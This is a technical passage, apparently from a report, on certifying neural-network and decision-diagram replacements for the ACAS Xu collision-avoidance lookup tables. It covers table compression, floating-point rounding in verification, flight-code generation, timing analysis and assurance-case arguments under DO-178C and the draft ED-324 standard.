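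The same is true with all speeds included. The adversarial network failed in about 2.43 million boxes, and each now needs 40 bytes because its corners have five coordinates. The list takes 97 MB, while the standard's table for one value of τ takes 45 MB with advisories only and 449 MB with costs. The developers could instead store one bit per box to show whether it passed, which takes 4.6 MB, but they would still have to store the table entries for the boxes that failed.

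### Checking every grid point instead

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a simpler hybrid in 2026. They run the network at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network makes a mistake, rather than proving anything about boxes. In flight, the unit rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, uses the stored advisory for that point if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

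They applied this to HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight τ values and five previous advisories, and each covers 53,792 states. VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each covers 4,053,465 states.

The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of units per layer, the activation function and the training target, and trained every combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Adding units made the results vary more between training runs without improving the median. ReLU did better than two newer activation functions, LeakyReLU and GELU, perhaps because its sharp corners suit a function that jumps from one advisory to another.

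Training on the winning advisory alone also worked much better than training on all the costs, especially for small networks. The Damour group had found the opposite, but Christensen and colleagues point out that the group tried advisory-only training on just one design, a wide tapering network intended for learning costs. The two studies also used different tables, so neither settles which method is better for the standard's table.

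The final HCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 units and match the table in 99.65% of states on average. The VCAS networks have five such layers and match it in 97.77%. With the stored corrections, the HCAS networks take 4.76 MiB and the VCAS networks take 222.83 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). The corrections make up about a third of the HCAS total but more than 99% of the VCAS total.

### Whether the sweep meets EASA's objectives

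Christensen and colleagues claim that checking every grid point meets three of EASA's main objectives: LM-04, which requires generalisation bounds, and LM-10 and IMP-11, which require verification of the trained network and of the version that runs on the aircraft. They also argue that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the stored corrections fix all its errors. This is true in a sense, but an untrained network would also pass, with nearly the whole table stored as corrections, so passing shows little about the network's quality.

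Real states almost always fall between grid points, and the claim about LM-04 is sound only because the unit rounds them to the grid. The network therefore receives only inputs that the developers have checked, and it matches the rounded table exactly for every state in range.

However, the sweep cannot show that the grid point's advisory is right for the aircraft's true position. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change the angle to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 5,000 feet, that moves the intruder about 390 feet sideways, which is large given that a separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. The network cannot correct these errors because they come from the grid.

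The guarantee also depends on what the table-based unit does between grid points. If it interpolates, as Christensen and colleagues believe the original implementations do, the hybrid could give different advisories from the unit's between those points. If it uses the nearest grid point, as Boniol and colleagues report, rounding reproduces its behaviour exactly and the guarantee also covers the continuous range. The claim would then be stronger for the real ACAS Xu than the German researchers suggest.

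LM-10 is harder to satisfy because it depends on the requirements. If the only requirement is to give the table's advisory in every state, the sweep verifies it completely. But ACAS Xu also needs the costs, and networks trained only on the winning advisory do not provide them, so the sweep verifies a narrower function than the one in the standard.

IMP-11 applies to the network after its conversion for the aircraft, so a developer would have to repeat the sweep on the flight computer, which should be practical. At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, a sweep takes about 45 seconds for HCAS and half an hour for VCAS. A sweep of the standard's 449 million states would take about 64 hours on the slowest board that Boniol and colleagues tested.

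Christensen and colleagues also say that the sweep meets the stability and robustness objectives as a by-product. These claims are weaker, because checking each grid point separately does not show how often a small measurement error would move a state into a neighbouring cell with a different advisory. The sweep produces the data needed to calculate this, but someone still has to do the calculation and decide whether the result is acceptable.

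### A plain table is smaller than the hybrid

Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with a table of at least 4 GiB and report a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HCAS and a little over tenfold for VCAS. But 4 GiB is the size of a full ACAS Xu table, with five costs per state and a wide range of speeds. The hybrids replace much smaller tables and store no costs. A fair baseline would be the same small tables with only the winning advisory in each state:

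HCAS: 40 × 53,792 × 1 byte = 2,151,680 bytes, or about 2 MiB

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 × 1 byte = 36,481,185 bytes, or about 35 MiB

Both plain tables are smaller than the hybrids as built. They can be smaller still, since three bits are enough for HCAS's five advisories and four for VCAS's nine.

| | HCAS (MiB) | VCAS (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid as built | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Its networks alone | 3.22 | 1.44 |
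| Plain table, one byte per state | 2.05 | 34.8 |
| Plain table, three or four bits per state | 0.77 | 17.4 |

For HCAS, no improvement to the safety net would make the system smaller than the table. Each network alone takes 84 kB, while the part of the table it replaces takes 54 kB at one byte per state.

The VCAS networks compress the table to about a twenty-fourth of its size, but the corrections are stored inefficiently. Each takes about 280 bytes because the researchers used a general-purpose search structure that was easy to audit. They estimate that a better encoding would reduce the VCAS hybrid to 20 MiB, though their figure of 17 bytes per correction implies about 15 MiB. Both sizes are smaller than a one-byte table, but 20 MiB is still larger than the four-bit table.

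A short calculation shows how accurate a network has to be before the hybrid saves memory. Let N be the number of states, S the size of the networks in bytes, e the share of states they get wrong, b the number of bytes per correction and t the number of bytes per state in the plain table. The hybrid is smaller if S + eNb < Nt, which means

e < (t − S/N) / b

For VCAS with 17-byte corrections, the error rate e must be below 5.6% to beat the one-byte table and below 2.7% to beat the four-bit table. The networks' error rate is 2.23%, so the improved hybrid would narrowly beat the four-bit table. With 280-byte corrections, e must be below 0.34% to beat the one-byte table, and the networks' rate is far above that.

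Christensen and colleagues warn that HCAS and VCAS are proofs of concept and that their sizes are not estimates for a production system. They estimate that a full-scale ACAS Xu grid with steps like those of HCAS would have about 1.2 billion states for each pairing of τ and previous advisory. The standard's actual grid has only about 9 million. Both are much larger than the 53,792 states of an HCAS network, so a network could save more memory on the real system than on HCAS. The study's main value is its method, and the researchers have published all their code and networks.

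### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues store the table's advisories exactly in binary decision diagrams, where a series of yes-or-no questions leads to an advisory. A diagram resembles a decision tree, except that it stores identical subtrees only once.

Suppose a simple system orders a turn if the intruder is at the same height and is either near or closing. There are three questions, so a table needs eight entries and a full decision tree needs seven questions spread over its branches. If the diagram asks about height first, it needs only three:

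- Is the intruder at the same height? If not, clear of conflict.
- Is it near? If so, turn.
- Is it closing? If so, turn. If not, clear of conflict.

The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. If distance comes first, then height, then closing, the diagram needs four questions, because the height question has to appear in both the near and distant branches. In a large diagram, a poor order can add hundreds of thousands of questions.

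To apply this to ACAS Xu, the researchers number the values of each variable and write the numbers in binary. The six variables need 30 bits in total, and each question is about one bit. The researchers use Gray code, in which consecutive values differ by only one bit. Going from 7 to 8 changes four bits in ordinary binary (0111 to 1000) but only one in Gray code (0100 to 1100). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so keeping their codes similar lets more branches share copies.

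For each previous advisory, the researchers build one diagram for each of the five possible outputs and check that every state belongs to exactly one diagram. They can then leave out the largest diagram, since any state that belongs to none of the other four must belong to it. Software also searches for a better order of questions. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

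The compiled diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for each original table. All five together take about 12 MB. The researchers checked the generated code against every entry in the tables and found no differences.

As with the German hybrids, part of the reduction comes from dropping the costs. A plain advisory table with one byte per state would take 90 MB, so the diagrams are 32 to 50 times smaller than that, not several hundred times. The reduction is still needed, because plain advisory tables for all five previous advisories would take 449 MB, or 168 MB at three bits per state, which is more than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for existing avionics.

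| Representation of one of the standard's tables | Size (MB) | Advisories | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 | exact | exact |
| One byte per state | 90 | exact | none |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 | exact | none |
| Nine networks | 0.5 | approximate | approximate |
| Nine networks with a safety net | at least 65 | match a corner of the box | approximate |

The 65 MB figure, which applies with one input fixed, comes from the 2023 doctoral thesis of Arthur Clavière, a member of the Damour group. A more compact safety net would reduce that figure, but would probably not make the hybrid competitive. In a simple list, each correction needs at least five bytes, including four to identify the grid point. By the earlier formula, the hybrid would be smaller than a diagram only if the networks matched the table in more than 99.5 to 99.7% of states. The networks that Boniol and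 colleagues tested matched the table in at most 70% of the states that call for a manoeuvre.

### Speed and ease of checking

The diagrams are also fast. Boniol and colleagues ran ten million random states through a network and a diagram on a desktop computer and four small boards. These are the times in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | Network, slowest | Diagram, average | Diagram, slowest |
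|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |

For comparison, the original table averaged 123 microseconds on the desktop. Evaluating a diagram takes at most a few dozen tests, while evaluating a network takes about 13,000 multiplications. The network measurements may be wrong, though, because the fastest network run on the desktop took 0.009 microseconds, too short for a processor to do that much arithmetic. If some runs ended early, the true averages for the network would be even higher.

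Both methods are fast enough for a unit that gives an advisory once a second, even with 30 intruders and several possible states for each. The slowest times are the slowest the researchers observed, not proven limits. On a programmable chip, where no operating system interrupts the calculation, the diagram always took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. However, the diagram for one of the five tables used more than 70% of the chip's block memory, and all five would need roughly three times the memory available.

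A diagram is also easy to check, which matters more for certification. Once the order of questions is fixed, each table has only one fully reduced diagram, so a second team could build it independently from the standard and compare the two question by question. Networks can't be compared this way because infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. At the average desktop speed, a program could also check the diagrams' answers against all 449 million table entries in under four minutes.

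The generated program has about 1.5 million lines of C, nearly all of which encode the questions. Reviewing that much code under DO-178C would be a considerable burden. A developer could instead store the diagram as data and write a small program to follow it. The data might then qualify as a parameter data item, with the exhaustive comparison as evidence that it is correct.

### When a network is still worth certifying

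A unit that needs only the winning advisory has little reason to use a network. The diagram is exact, small and fast. It contains no learned component, so its developer would not have to meet the learning-assurance objectives or wait for EASA to accept machine learning at Level B.

The full ACAS Xu also needs the costs. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot handle several intruders. Even with one intruder, a case they present as fully supported, the unit uses the costs to average over possible states and to make its in-flight adjustments.

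Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the minimum cost to a diagram would take about 15 more bits and make it much larger. They suggest saving space by handling the large, simple clear-of-conflict regions separately. No one yet knows whether the costs can be stored exactly in a small enough form, and that uncertainty is currently the best argument for a network. The 45 original networks take up 2.4 MB and produce approximate costs for every advisory.

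A safety net for such a network should correct errors in the costs, not just in the advisory. Suppose the unit rounds its inputs and the developer stores a correction wherever any of the network's costs differs from the table's by more than a tolerance ε. Every cost the unit uses is then within ε of the table's, and so is every weighted average, because the weights add up to 1. If the two lowest averages in the table differ by more than 2ε, the corrected network chooses the same advisory as the table. When the unit adds the costs for k intruders, the difference must exceed 2kε.

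In the earlier example with two possible states, the table's averages were 13.2 for weak left and 14.0 for clear of conflict. To guarantee the right choice, ε would have to be below 0.4, but the network's largest error was 2. A smaller tolerance strengthens the guarantee but lengthens the list of corrections, particularly where the costs jump by thousands. None of the three groups reports how long that list would be, so it is unknown whether a network that keeps the costs would save enough memory.

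A network might also have an advantage if the table were too large to compute. A joint table for two intruders would need another distance, two more angles and another speed, which would make each 90-million-state table about 750,000 times larger. No aircraft could carry a table that size, so a network would be much more useful. It would also be harder to verify than the present network, because its developer could not check it against every table entry.

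## Turning the trained network into flight software

Developers train a network inside a large software library and use solvers to check a mathematical description of it. The aircraft runs a separate, small program, compiled for one processor, that does the same arithmetic with rounded numbers. The developer has to show that this program behaves like the verified network.

Much of this work is familiar to avionics engineers, because the finished network specifies the required arithmetic completely and they know how to check a program against an exact specification. Vidot and colleagues say that putting a model on board raises "classical implementation concerns", such as memory limits and predictable behaviour. Rounding is the less familiar problem, because it can invalidate a proof about the network.

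### From weights to an executable

In most industries, developers pass the trained network to a deployment framework, which decides at run time how to execute it. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, explain why this is unacceptable for highly critical functions. The framework reveals little about what it computes where, and it may alter the network slightly, for instance by shortening numbers to suit an accelerator chip. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 instead asks developers to preserve the network's meaning at each step:

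1. Freeze the weights and export the network in a format with only one possible interpretation.
2. Generate source code from that description.
3. Compile the code and load it on the target processor.

Even exporting the trained network can introduce errors. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of a layer type used in vision networks, for which the training frameworks Keras and PyTorch pad different sides of the image. The ACAS Xu networks have no such layers, but they rescale every input before the first layer. If the flight code subtracts the wrong mean from the distance, all the network's outputs can be wrong even when every weight is correct.

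ONERA's code generator, ACETONE, handles the second step. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) designed it to produce C code that preserves the network's behaviour and whose maximum running time can be calculated. It writes a separate block of loops for each layer, fixes all memory sizes in advance and puts the weights in their own files. A reviewer can therefore match each block to a layer and each stored number to a weight, although nobody can trace a weight to a function such as turning away from an intruder.

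Many DO-178C objectives therefore apply without change. Dmitriev and colleagues found no difference between a network and ordinary software in producing the executable and loading it on the target. They also concluded that a network can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance at any level. If the network serves as the low-level requirements, reviewers can check that the code complies with them. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* notes that the code checks also cover stack usage, timing and run-time errors. Developers need to qualify ACETONE only if they rely on it to skip any of the review or testing of the generated C.

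Some settings let the compiler reorder sums, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. Either change can alter a network's outputs. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the standard requires only Level A developers to do extra verification of compiled code that does not trace to the source, but Level B developers should keep these settings fixed too.

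Pruning a network or storing its weights in fewer bits produces a different network, so developers should do either before verification. Both would help ACAS Xu little, because halving the precision would save only 1.2 MB and pruning worked poorly when Julian and colleagues tried it.

### How rounding can change an advisory

Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and rounds after every addition. The advisory "weak left" has a cost of 8.5. The cost of "clear of conflict" is the sum of 1,000, 0.4, 0.4 and −992.

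| Calculation | Cost of clear of conflict | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8.8 | weak left |
| Rounded, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 992 | 8 | clear of conflict |
| Rounded, adding 0.4 + 0.4 + 1,000 − 992 | 9 | weak left |

In the second row, rounding removes each 0.4 when the computer adds it to 1,000. In the third, the computer adds the two small terms first, and their sum is large enough to change the total. The weights and inputs are the same in both rows, but the order of addition changes whether the pilot receives an advisory to turn.

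Flight software would normally keep about seven digits, so two costs must be much closer before rounding can reverse their order. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A single reversal also matters little if the network's cost estimates are right, because the two advisories are then almost equally good.

The greater concern is that a proof about the network may not hold for the program on the aircraft. Many solvers treat the network's values as real numbers with unlimited digits, but the program rounds them. A solver may therefore prove that the network never advises a strong right turn in some region, even though the program does so at a few points there.

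### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a network give an answer that a proof had ruled out. They used the MIPVerify solver to prove that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, found the altered image closest to failing, and then made tiny random changes to it. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the same layers, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a wrong answer that the solver had ruled out. The implementation with a faster but less accurate method of calculation failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the others failed in 8 to 18 each.

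Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. One contains a unit that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network uses the result to switch its behaviour. Its accuracy at reading handwritten digits is 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other networks behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added, which can change with the software library, the processor or the number of images processed together. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, and each missed at least two of the planted faults. One of the ten was DeepPoly, which the Damour group used to check its boxes for the hybrid ACAS Xu.

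Somebody has to plant such a fault, though, and a manufacturer trains its own networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the ordinary risk. Murray tested three normally trained image networks against guarantees calculated in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a search found failures only for guarantees against input changes of about two millionths or less, which are smaller than researchers usually consider. In 16-bit arithmetic, failures appeared at changes thousands of times larger, which is a good reason not to reduce precision without a new analysis.

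Murray then added a million to every unit in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. This made almost no difference in exact arithmetic, and the network's accuracy barely changed. But at least 24 of the 9,549 test images with guarantees now had a counterexample. Rounding causes the largest errors when large intermediate numbers cancel to leave a small difference. ACAS Xu costs can be in the thousands while the choice of advisory depends on much smaller differences, so a developer should calculate the effect of rounding rather than assume it is negligible.

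### Making the evidence cover the program

One remedy is for the solver to model the arithmetic the aircraft's computer performs. Szász and colleagues prove that simple bounds on a sum are reliable if they are computed with the same order of operations, precision and rounding rule as the program. Generated C code running on one processor core can have a fixed order of operations if the compiler preserves it. The order is not fixed in software that divides the work differently from run to run.

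Another remedy is to prove each property with a margin. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a sum of n products to about

n × u × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For a unit with 50 inputs and a bias, the limit is about three millionths of that sum. It holds for any order of addition. Carrying these limits through all the layers gives a maximum error ε for each cost. To show that the aircraft's program never advises strong right in a region, the solver must then prove that some other advisory is always cheaper by more than 2ε.

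Murray's method applies the same idea to guarantees about image classifiers. It calculates how much rounding could change the outputs anywhere in a region, then requires that much extra margin. Each check takes milliseconds, and the underlying theory has been verified with a proof assistant. The method also allows for rounding in the checker's own calculations, which developers need to account for too. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, such as by proving a property for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. Without a calculated error limit, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough.

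A developer could in principle avoid the gap by proving properties of the C code itself, but current tools are not ready for this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

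For ACAS Xu, the simplest remedy is to round the inputs and check every grid point, as Christensen and colleagues do. Jia and Rinard did this in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) for networks trained on a modified version of the HCAS tables. Checking all 860,672 states took less than a second, even for a network with seven layers of 100 units, while a conventional solver needed 171 seconds to check one property of that network.

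The result is exact only for the program the researchers ran, which processed many states at once on a workstation. Batch size can change the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, so a developer should run the sweep with the flight executable on the target processor, one state at a time, as it will run in flight. This tests the weights, code, compiler and processor together, without assumptions about rounding.

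If the unit does not round its inputs, a sweep still catches conversion errors, but the points between those tested need a proof with a margin. Comparing the program's costs with those from the training software is also useful, but weaker. Pagetti reports that ACETONE's outputs match to about 10⁻⁶. If that figure applies to costs scaled to a range of one, and the original costs span 15,000, the difference is about 0.015 in the table's units. That is small compared with the compression errors, but it was observed in tests and is not a proven maximum. It also falls short of exact reproduction, which Gauffriau and colleagues describe as the draft standard's aim. An applicant would need to agree a tolerance with the authority and justify it.

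### How long the program can take

The unit must finish its calculations every second, so the developer needs to know the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on the target processor. Rapita Systems notes that DO-178C requires developers to consider compiler options, linker options and hardware features when they examine this time.

A fixed feed-forward network suits worst-case execution time analysis well. Every run performs the same multiplications in the same order, and every loop has a known length. Only the ReLU steps depend on the data, and each has two outcomes. How the code is written still matters. Pagetti gives results for a tapering ACAS Xu network, using C code from three generators. The measured times come from a fast ARM processor, while the analysis tool OTAWA calculated the limits for a simpler one.

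| Generator | Measured time (thousand cycles) | Calculated limit (thousand cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 534 | 6,128 |
| uTVM | 682 | 6,765 |
| Keras2C | 1,104 | 36,838 |

The two columns are for different processors, so the gap between them does not show how conservative the limits are. Within the second column, however, the limit for Keras2C is six times that for ACETONE. Keras2C selects each layer's code through a pointer, and OTAWA cannot determine which layer will run, so it assumes the slowest layer of that type every time.

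The calculated limit matters because the unit has to reserve that much time. If there are 30 intruders with five possible states each, the unit must run a network 150 times. On a processor running at a billion cycles per second, this takes 0.08 seconds at ACETONE's measured speed but 0.92 seconds at its calculated limit, which is almost the whole update cycle. With Keras2C's limit it would take 5.5 seconds, and the design would fail the timing analysis even if it always finished on time in practice.

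Caches make it harder to calculate tight limits on execution time. One network's weights take 53 KB, more than many processors hold in their fastest cache, and the next intruder may need a different network. Multiple cores add further delays when they compete for memory. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports running a vision network on four cores, where one layer took far longer in one of ten measurements than in the other nine. The researchers add a margin to cover such interference, but determining its size is outside the scope of their study. OTAWA does not support the processor they used.

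Running that network on four cores made it only 8% faster, because its two most expensive layers had to run in sequence. The layers of an ACAS Xu network form a single chain, so dividing them between cores would save no time. A developer could instead have each core process different intruders, but would still have to account for the cores competing for memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not think aviation is ready for dedicated accelerators yet, and networks this small do not need them.

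### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining changes the weights but usually leaves the code alone. If the weights count as low-level requirements, retraining changes every one of those requirements, even though it looks like a data update. Changing the compiler or processor leaves the weights alone but can change the executable code.

| Evidence | New weights, same layers | New compiler or processor |
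|---|---|---|
| Review of the C code | keep | keep |
| Agreement with the table and proofs about the network | repeat | keep, if the rounding margin still holds |
| Safety net | rebuild | keep, if no advisory changes |
| Whole-encounter analysis | repeat | keep, if no advisory changes |
| Limits on rounding error | recalculate | recalculate if the arithmetic changes |
| Worst-case execution time | confirm | repeat |
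| Sweep of the executable on the target | repeat | repeat |

The timing limit needs confirming after retraining because some processors handle extremely small numbers more slowly, and new weights may produce more of them.

Using 45 separate networks reduces some of this work. If a developer retrains only one, the sweep needs to cover only that network's part of the table. For the standard's grid, that is about 9 million states, or 77 minutes of computing on the slowest board that Boniol and colleagues tested. The whole-encounter analysis is harder to split up, because one network's advisory determines which network runs next and where the aircraft will be. A change to one network can therefore lead to a collision while an unchanged network is giving the advisories.

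## Presenting the argument to the authority

By this stage, the developer of a neural ACAS Xu has proofs, simulations, tests of the flight code, a safety net, and counts of the network's disagreements with the table. No published standard defines how much of this evidence is enough for a learned component, so the developer has to agree a means of compliance with the authority for each project. The developer then has to organise the evidence into an argument that the authority's engineers can check step by step.

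### Agreeing a method where no standard fits

One option is a special condition, an extra rule for a single product with a novel feature. For example, Honeywell's new digital architecture for the Boeing 757-200 opens previously isolated electronics to outside networks, so in June 2026 the FAA published special conditions on protecting them from unauthorised access, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for repair stations. Individual decisions can later become general rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in the same month the FAA proposed updating its standards for transport aircraft to include approvals that it grants often.

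In other projects the rule is clear, but the applicant and the authority still have to agree on how to show compliance. The FAA handles this with an issue paper, which records the question, both sides' positions and the outcome. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item, which it has used for early machine-learning projects, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

A neural ACAS Xu would probably need a further agreement, because the Xu standard specifies the algorithm itself, including the tables. Under US regulations (14 CFR 21.618), a manufacturer that departs from the performance standard in a technical standard order must show that other design features provide an equivalent level of safety. The applicant would therefore have to justify both its method for assuring the networks and its replacement of the tables.

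Collins Aerospace, for example, sent the FAA a white paper on its cruise-altitude function, describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The resulting issue paper covers several technical standard orders. A white paper on ACAS Xu could be more complete, because the reference table supplies both the requirements and the data. But ACAS Xu would probably need Level B, whereas Collins chose a Level D function so that both sides could work out the new kinds of evidence without much risk to safety.

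### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Most notations for drawing one derive from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The Damour group, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used a version from RESSAC, a European industry project. It has these elements:

- a claim, which is a conclusion that the applicant wants the authority to accept;
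- evidence, such as a test report or a proof;
- reasoning, which explains why the evidence supports the claim;
- backing, which gives grounds for trusting the reasoning;
- a defeater, which is a circumstance in which the claim might be false;
- context, such as definitions and the conditions under which the argument applies.

A claim can rest on smaller claims, so a full case forms a tree with evidence at the ends of its branches.

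This structure helps with a problem that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C, which seldom explains why a set of objectives is enough. A developer who wants to replace structural coverage with a proof must write down in the assurance case why the proof is an adequate replacement. A reviewer can then reject that step without rejecting the rest of the argument. However, a neat diagram can make a poor argument look complete. The notation has no rule for how strong the evidence must be, so the authority still has to judge every step.

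### The ACAS Xu case

The Damour group's case has about 120 elements, which cover the development of the whole collision-avoidance system against the objectives of ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. The case is meant to show that the learned part is complete and correct with respect to the system and safety requirements, and that its developers worked with enough discipline to make dangerous errors unlikely. The group published three branches of the case, on requirements, robustness and validation.

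In the requirements branch, the group claims that the developers have captured the system's functional and performance requirements. For the functional requirements, it reasons that the table's decisions define correct behaviour. The networks and the safety net must therefore both reproduce those decisions, and the logic that switches between the two must choose correctly.

The robustness branch contains the group's proofs. In the outline below, the claim, reasoning and evidence come from the group's description, while the backing and defeaters are ones an authority could reasonably ask for.

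| Element | Robustness branch |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developers have identified every real situation in which the network is not robust, and the design deals with it. |
| Reasoning | In each box of inputs, the network is acceptable if it gives only advisories that the table gives at the corners. In every other box, the unit uses the table. |
| Evidence | Solver results for 304,000 boxes, and the safety net for the boxes that failed |
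| Backing | The solvers never pass a bad box, and the boxes cover the whole design domain. |
| Defeaters | The aircraft fly at speeds that the boxes leave out, or rounding makes the flight program differ from the network that the solvers checked. |

Both defeaters are serious. The backing fails as it stands because the group fixed the speeds of both aircraft, though Pagetti's later checks at all speeds suggest that a developer could repair it. The developer could address the rounding defeater by adding proofs with a margin or a sweep of the flight program. The developer would attach this evidence to the case at the point where the doubt arose, so the reviewer could see whether it resolves it.

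The validation branch concerns whether the requirements are the right ones. The group starts from the fact that authorities have recognised the standardised tables, which might suggest that a correct copy needs no further validation. It then adds a defeater, that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, because nobody can trace a network's weights to its functions. To address this, the group runs the network-based design and the real table through the same simulated encounters and compares the outcomes. Slides by Pagetti (2022) list the simulator built for this comparison among the group's results.

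Several of the same people developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). The paper sets out patterns of argument for the objectives of the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 and applies them to ACAS Xu. Other applicants could reuse the patterns with their own evidence. However, the standard is unfinished, and Gabreau and colleagues warn that they may have to change parts of the argument to match the final text. They also warn that the argument represents their own interpretation of the draft, not the committee's.

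### Whether agreement with the table amounts to compliance

The central argument is short:

1. Authorities recognise the standard that contains the table.
2. The new unit gives the table's advisory in every state.
3. Therefore the new unit complies with the standard.

In the United States, the first step was premature in 2021 but is sounder now, because the FAA adopted the Xu standard in February 2026.

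A bigger problem for the argument is that the standard the authorities recognised describes a complete unit. Its safety case depends on the table working together with the trackers, the rule for inputs between grid points, the averaging over possible states, the in-flight adjustments and the merging of results for several intruders. As the earlier example with two possible states showed, a network can match the table's advisory in every state and still lead the unit to issue a different advisory.

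Coordination is another example. When both aircraft carry collision-avoidance units, the units exchange messages so that the aircraft do not steer toward each other. A message can rule out the best advisory, the one with the lowest cost, and the unit then needs the next best. The network that Julian and colleagues tested in 2018 matched the table's top two advisories much less often than it matched the best one alone. A developer who proved agreement only on the best advisory would have no evidence about cases where a message rules it out.

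The second step is also weaker than it looks, because the Damour group's hybrid can still differ from the table near the boundaries between advisories. Even a harmless difference could produce an unexpected result in the Xu standard's suite of test encounters. The applicant should run the whole unit through the suite early and agree with the authority on which differences, if any, are acceptable.

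Simulation can resolve some of these doubts by showing how small differences build up over an encounter. To cover the rest, the simulator would have to include the trackers, the in-flight adjustments and encounters between two equipped aircraft. Even then, it would not reveal faults that the network and the table share.

The developer could more easily defend the claim that replacing the table leaves the complete unit at least as safe as before. The US regulation requires something close to this from a manufacturer that departs from a standard. The developer could support the claim with a limit on the errors in the costs, the standard's test suite and simulations of the complete unit. The table would still be the main source of requirements, but the argument would no longer depend on the table being all that the authorities accepted. In practice, the developer would lack a baseline for comparison,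 since the first certified ACAS Xu unit is not due until 2027.

### ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard

If authorities accepted a standard for machine learning as they accept DO-178C for software, applicants would have less to negotiate from scratch. EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, the aim is a standard that authorities can recognise as a means of compliance.

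In August 2025, the committee described a draft standard to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers airborne and air traffic control systems, and both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. It does not cover information security or human factors. The ACAS Xu networks meet the condition on training, but applicants cannot use the standard for anything above Level C, which would probably exclude a neural ACAS Xu. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

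The draft defines a new unit of engineering, the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers assure it as a single entity. For ACAS Xu, it would presumably contain the 45 networks and the code that rescales their inputs. The check module and the safety net could stay outside it as ordinary software.

The life cycle resembles EASA's W-shaped process and fits between existing standards. System engineers first assess the hazards and assign requirements to the constituent under ARP4754B, the successor to ARP4754A. After the learning cycle, developers implement the model under DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware, then test the whole system under ARP4754B.

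DO-178C and DO-254 remain unchanged, but neither covers the check that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers can make this check only after integrating the model into the wider software or system. For ACAS Xu, they could do most of it by running the network on the flight computer at every point in the lookup table.

The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. These two statements are compatible only if the requirements specify how much error is acceptable. If an ACAS Xu developer required only that the network copy the table, a single wrong entry would make the network incorrect. To avoid this, the requirement would have to include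 a tolerance or cover the network and its safety net together.

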